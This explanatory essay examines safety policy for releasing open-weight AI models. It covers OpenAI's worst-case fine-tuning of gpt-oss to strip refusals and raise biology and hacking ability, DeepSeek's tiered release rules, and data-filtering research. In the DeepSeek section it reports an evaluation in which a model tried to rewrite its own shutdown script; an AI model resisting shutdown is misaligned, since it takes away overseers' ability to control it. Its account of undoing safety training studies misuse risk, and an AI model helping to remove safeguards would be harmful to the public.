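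Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded on the company's website to reports that officials might forbid US companies to use Chinese models. He argued that such a ban would do little against cyberattacks or biological attacks, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities were a public good. But he thought open-weight models might carry more risk than closed ones, for much the same reasons that Seger and her co-authors had given.

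Amodei called for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, tighter controls on chip exports to China, and action against large-scale distillation. He wanted to use the tests to determine whether open models are more dangerous. He agreed with the letter that open weights widen access, increase competition and give customers more control. But he rejected the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He gave biology as a counterexample, because a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defence takes years even in the best case.

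Amodei's doubt about defenders is also close to their tentative conclusion, and his example is a good one, although he offered no measurements either. His testing proposal does not require deciding the question in advance, but he left open whether models would be fine-tuned before testing, and whether the proposal would deal with harmful fine-tuning depends on that. A regulator who tested an open-weight model only in the form its developer submitted would learn how well it refuses, but not what it could do after retraining. Amodei also acknowledged that the tests would have to be global to be effective, which would require China's cooperation.

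Both sides had money at stake. Amodei admitted that a ban on Chinese open models would remove some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors, but denied that this was his aim. Nvidia sells the chips people use to run open models, and Meta was about to release new open models. But commercial interest doesn't predict everyone's position, because OpenAI and Google signed the letter even though they, like Anthropic, sell access to closed models.

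### Muse Spark Open and Muse Wonder

On 10 August, Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on a personal computer. Zuckerberg published a long essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, with it. He warned that if a few people, companies or governments controlled superintelligence, everyone else would be worse off, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026). He also defended distillation, on the principle that people may learn from anything they can observe.

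The danger of concentrated power is a serious reason to accept some risk of misuse, but it doesn't reduce that risk or show how large it is. Meta also had business reasons. *Meta Reopens Its Models*, an analyst's note (Patience, 2026), interprets the release as a way to get Meta's AI onto hardware it does not control. The note also reports that Meta planned a new independent board to oversee model releases, and that it promised to open Muse Spark 1.2 only five days after launching it as a closed model.

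Meta kept that promise on 15 October, when it released Muse Spark 1.2 under the name Muse Spark Open. The model has 816 billion weights, more than eleven times as many as the largest Llama 2, and runs on two high-end desktop computers. Meta kept a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed. Alexandr Wang, speaking for Meta, said that the company generally does not open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). He also hoped that open AI development would stay centred in the United States and expected Chinese developers to use the model. Kitson adds that the EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation requirements. That exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risks, so it may be of little use to Meta for its most capable models.

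Meta avoids the fine-tuning objection for its strongest model, Muse Wonder, by keeping it closed. It is unclear from Wang's reasons how much the decision was about misuse, and Meta also has a business reason to keep its best model closed, since it sells access to its models.

The objection still applies to Muse Spark Open. In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta acknowledged that open weights raise their own considerations and said it had therefore given the model additional safety training. It reported strong safeguards across the risk categories it measured. Fine-tuning might undo that training, and the same announcement directs users to software for training the model further. That software has ordinary uses, and being able to adapt a model is a major reason for having its weights.

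Meta also said that the model met its framework's thresholds for release, which could be stronger evidence than the refusals. If Muse Spark Open stayed below the thresholds even after Meta trained it in dangerous subjects, as the April framework required, a misuser would gain little by removing its safeguards. But if it stayed below them only because of the added safety training, fine-tuning could push it back above them. The announcement mentions no test after harmful fine-tuning, though some other developers had already published such tests for their own open models. Meta referred readers to the model's documentation for detailed results and said a full evaluation report would be available soon.

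## 2025 and 2026: testing what fine-tuning could do before release

The best known of those tests came from OpenAI in August 2025, with the release of its open-weight language model gpt-oss. Developers of earlier open models, including Meta and Google, had reported how often their models refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) argued that this approach had a basic flaw, because such figures describe the model as released and a determined attacker will change it first. So the OpenAI team tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could and measured how dangerous it became.

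In a worst-case fine-tuning test, a developer fine-tunes its own model for dangerous tasks before release to learn what someone misusing it could get from it. Seger and her co-authors had asked for this kind of assessment in 2023. Developers running the test assume that refusals can be removed cheaply and measure what the model can do afterwards, which the Llama 2 experiments had not shown.

### How dangerous OpenAI could make gpt-oss

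Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had technical skill, good data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They took the role of this attacker and fine-tuned the larger of the two gpt-oss models using OpenAI's own training methods. They kept the altered versions private.

OpenAI's team first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its general ability. The team then went further than the 2023 experimenters by trying to add abilities, training one version on biology problems with access to a web browser and another on hacking exercises. OpenAI also tracks the risk of AI that improves itself, but the team left this out because they thought gpt-oss was far from being able to do so.

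They judged the results partly by a fixed threshold, the "High" capability level in OpenAI's safety framework. A model reaches that level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they would otherwise have, in creating a known biological threat. The team also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models from Chinese developers (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3) and with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below High.

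Training substantially raised many of the biology scores, partly because the model stopped refusing and partly because it got better at the subject. On a test requiring long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released gpt-oss scored 0 because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored above the experts' roughly 20%. It was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after extra training on that skill.

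On OpenAI's four main biology tests, the fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the other three. The results were less reassuring on four more tests run with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, where the model did about as well as o3 on average and about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. The paper's abstract describes the fine-tuned gpt-oss as a model that "underperforms" o3, which fits OpenAI's tests better than SecureBio's.

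Fine-tuning improved hacking much less. The team trained the model on 264 practice challenges, and its score on a separate professional-level set rose only slightly, within the margin of error. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. In five simulated computer networks, no model, including o3, completed an attack without hints. The original gpt-oss never refused these tasks, so fine-tuning had no refusals to remove. Most failures came from managing time badly, misusing tools or abandoning promising approaches too early, which had little to do with hacking itself.

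According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field, even after thorough fine-tuning with OpenAI's best methods. The company also found that another open-weight model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss's scores on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues judged the marginal risk small and wrote that their results had contributed to the decision to release.

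That second finding compares the other models with gpt-oss before the harmful fine-tuning. The fine-tuned version was generally the strongest open model in biology, though often by a small margin. Wallace and colleagues had not fine-tuned the competing models, so they probably overstated the gap. But their comparison with o3 erred in the other direction. In biology, they used a version without refusals to represent what an attacker might get by jailbreaking the closed model. No outsider has that version, and OpenAI can ban people who misuse the ordinary one.

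The evidence still supports the release fairly well, and it is far better evidence than a refusal rate. It does not show that gpt-oss was far below the threshold. OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, a newer closed product, as High in biology.

### Inkling, and a fine-tuning study without scores

Thinking Machines, the start-up led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released its first model, Inkling, for download in July 2026. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the company was concentrating on customisation instead of trying to beat OpenAI and Anthropic on benchmarks. The company sells Tinker, a service for fine-tuning models, so it has a commercial reason to want models that people can change.

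Thinking Machines described its safety assessment in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), published on 31 July, about two weeks after it released the weights. The main question was whether Inkling and a smaller version would add material risk beyond that posed by existing open-weight models. The company tested the models for dangerous knowledge and the ability to use it, and gave four outside organisations early access. One of them, FAR.AI, tried to draw out dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company's own results were in line with those of other open-weight models, and it concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk.

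The assessment also included a fine-tuning study meant to bring out the models' worst-case abilities, but the fine-tuning that Thinking Machines describes only removed refusals. OpenAI had also trained gpt-oss in the dangerous subjects themselves, as a well-funded attacker might. Thinking Machines published no scores, so outsiders cannot tell how close Inkling came to other models or to any level that would have stopped the release. The conclusion is plausible for a model that its developer places behind the frontier, but readers largely cannot check it.

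Thinking Machines looked beyond test scores and considered whether Inkling might make an existing dangerous ability easier to use, because the model handles images and sound as well as text and is easy to customise. Wallace and colleagues had listed ease of fine-tuning among the things their scores did not measure.

For more capable models, the company proposes a gradual release, starting with a monitored API, then hosted fine-tuning, and perhaps eventually open weights. Hosted fine-tuning gives people more ways to misuse a model than an ordinary API does, but the host can still monitor what customers do and cut them off. The proposal is close to the structured access that Seger and her co-authors recommended, but Thinking Machines treats gradual release mainly as a way to collect evidence and give defenders time. The company has not yet said what evidence would justify each step or halt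 the process.

### DeepSeek's three tiers

On 3 December 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose models are among the most widely used open-weight ones, published rules for deciding which future models to open. The policy requires separate approval to release a model's weights, even if the model has been cleared for the company's website or API. DeepSeek assesses each candidate in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over the AI. A model gets a separate tier in each area, so it can face the strictest rules in biology even if its average is unremarkable.

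Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* sets out the tiers:

- **L1:** the model is weaker than the strongest open-weight model in that area. DeepSeek may release its weights after the ordinary safety assessment.
- **L2:** it matches or exceeds the strongest open-weight model but falls short of the leading closed ones. DeepSeek must analyse how close it comes to certain "red lines", reduce the risks and get approval from a new ethics committee.
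- **L3:** it matches or exceeds the leading models of any kind. DeepSeek may not release the weights unless it has documented a sufficient safety margin between the remaining risk and the red lines.

The L3 rule puts the burden of proof on the developer, as MIRI had urged in 2024, but the developer also decides whether it has met that burden. DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits and does not promise to publish its full safety-margin analyses, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from the company's own teams, and may invite outside experts.

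DeepSeek will also test every open-weight candidate without the filters that run on its own servers, because those filters are not included when people download the model. ChinaTechNews describes an outside evaluation in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the company's filters and 12% of the time with them.

Removing the filters is a weaker test than fine-tuning, however, because the model's refusal training is still in place. On the long-answer biology questions, gpt-oss scored 0 because it refused to answer, and it would have scored 0 without filters too. Only fine-tuning revealed that it could outscore experts. It is unclear whether DeepSeek requires a test after harmful fine-tuning. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) and the other press accounts describe tests without service-level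 safeguards, but none mentions a test after harmful fine-tuning.

DeepSeek's approach to model behaviour has a related weakness. According to *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026), the company distinguishes a model that can deceive people but has no tendency to do so from one that has the tendency. This is sensible for a model on the company's own servers, but it gives much less assurance about published weights, since fine-tuning can change a model's tendencies without changing its abilities. For L2 models, DeepSeek does prefer protections that still work after release. If it applies that preference strictly, it should give refusal training little weight.

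### Small steps from a rising baseline

OpenAI, Thinking Machines and DeepSeek all compare a new model with the open models that already exist. This reasoning is sound for a single decision, because withholding a model achieves little if people can download an equally capable one. But every release also raises the baseline against which the next model is compared.

Suppose a hypothetical test scores a model's help with biological weapons from 0 to 100, experts agree that no model above 60 should be public, and the best open model scores 40. Every developer releases a model only if it scores no more than 3 points above the best open one. If each release scores the full 3 points higher, the first scores 43, the second 46, and the seventh 61, which is over the experts' limit even though every developer followed the rule. A fixed limit of 60 would have stopped the seventh release.

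The steps can come from different companies, and one developer's release can help the next developer. Axios reported that Thinking Machines used data generated by existing open models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, in the final phase of training Inkling.

Wallace and colleagues themselves warned that developers should consider absolute as well as marginal risk, because a series of open releases might otherwise reach High or worse without any clear jump. OpenAI's High threshold was an absolute limit, and Meta's framework of April 2026 also has fixed risk levels. Thinking Machines wrote that not advancing the frontier of dangerous abilities is "important but not sufficient" for release, but it has not published a fixed limit.

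DeepSeek applies its red-line analysis only to models at L2 and above. If another company published an open model that was already past a red line, DeepSeek could put anything weaker in L1, where the analysis isn't required. The NTIA had warned in 2024 against treating one unsafe release as permission for another. DeepSeek has some protection against this, because it says it will not release any model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. 程 (2026) reports in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* that DeepSeek will also record each model's cumulative contribution to a risk, not just its marginal one. It is not yet known how much weight DeepSeek will give the cumulative figure.

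Even a fixed threshold can become harder to reach over time. OpenAI defines its High threshold in biology by how much a model helps a novice beyond the resources they would otherwise have. If those resources come to include the previous year's open models, the same ability will count for less each year. Such a threshold works only if the developer also fixes the baseline, for instance as a novice with textbooks and a search engine.

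### What a test can miss

A worst-case test shows only how much harmful capability one team could draw out of a model in the time it had. Wallace and colleagues listed several ways their test might have fallen short. They used fairly little training data, and it left out some skills, such as attacks on previously unknown flaws in real software. Their tools were simple, and they did not try restoring the dangerous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Their results probably overestimate what a novice working alone could do, since the work took expertise that few novices have. A hostile state might do better than OpenAI, especially with private data of the kind Withers worried about in 2024.

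Methods also improve after a model's weights are released. The hacking results show how quickly such a finding can become outdated. In mid-2025 the OpenAI team thought the best models were still far less capable than expert hackers. By April 2026, according to Thinking Machines, Anthropic was reporting that its closed Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser, and had written working attacks without human guidance. This doesn't mean gpt-oss can now do the same, but many of its failures were in planning and tool use, which better software around a model can sometimes make up for. OpenAI can repeat the test with newer methods, but it can't recall the weights if the model then proves more dangerous.

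Developers can allow for this by leaving a wide margin below the threshold, which is the purpose of DeepSeek's L3 rule. They could also let outsiders run the fine-tuning, since a company that wants to release a model has little reason to try its hardest to make the model fail. The mandatory testing that Amodei called for in 2026 could provide this outside check if the testers were allowed to retrain the models. The tests are still voluntary and uneven, and Meta did not report one when it announced Muse Spark Open.

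### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

When DeepSeek finds a model's remaining risk unacceptable, its options include removing the dangerous ability before release, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). A developer can also try to prevent the model from learning the ability in the first place by filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data. Removing the model's refusals then does little to help someone misuse it, because they must also teach it the missing knowledge, which takes suitable data and more computing power.

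The most encouraging evidence is from O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, filtering out text related to biological threats, and then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge through fine-tuning. The filtered models held up well against up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of such text. That was more than ten times what protections added after the main training had withstood, and far more than the ten examples that had been enough to undo the refusals of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities in the filtered models.

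The protection failed when the researchers gave a model the missing information along with the question, as a search tool might. This is a serious gap, because people increasingly run models with web access. Wallace and colleagues attributed most of their gains in biology to giving the model a browser and removing its refusals. Filtering should still help where the dangerous information is hard to find online, or where a user cannot tell reliable information from unreliable.

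Milder filtering may do very little. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biological material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several other biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues then compared the model with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in this way. With refusals removed from both models, gpt-oss was no worse at biology than its general ability would predict. They found this somewhat reassuring because it may mean that an attacker would gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology data.

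Thinking Machines raises the possibility that larger models might also work out some of what a filter removed. The 6.9-billion-weight models of *Deep Ignorance* are too small to test this. Thinking Machines calls filtering an open research question, partly because dangerous and ordinary technical knowledge may overlap too much to separate cleanly. The missing data may also be easy to find, since a user retrained Evo, a genetic model, on viral data within a month.

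Hacking looks harder to filter out than biology because it depends heavily on general skill in programming and in carrying out long tasks, which customers want and no developer would remove. The gpt-oss results suggest the same, since the skills the model lacked were mostly these general ones.
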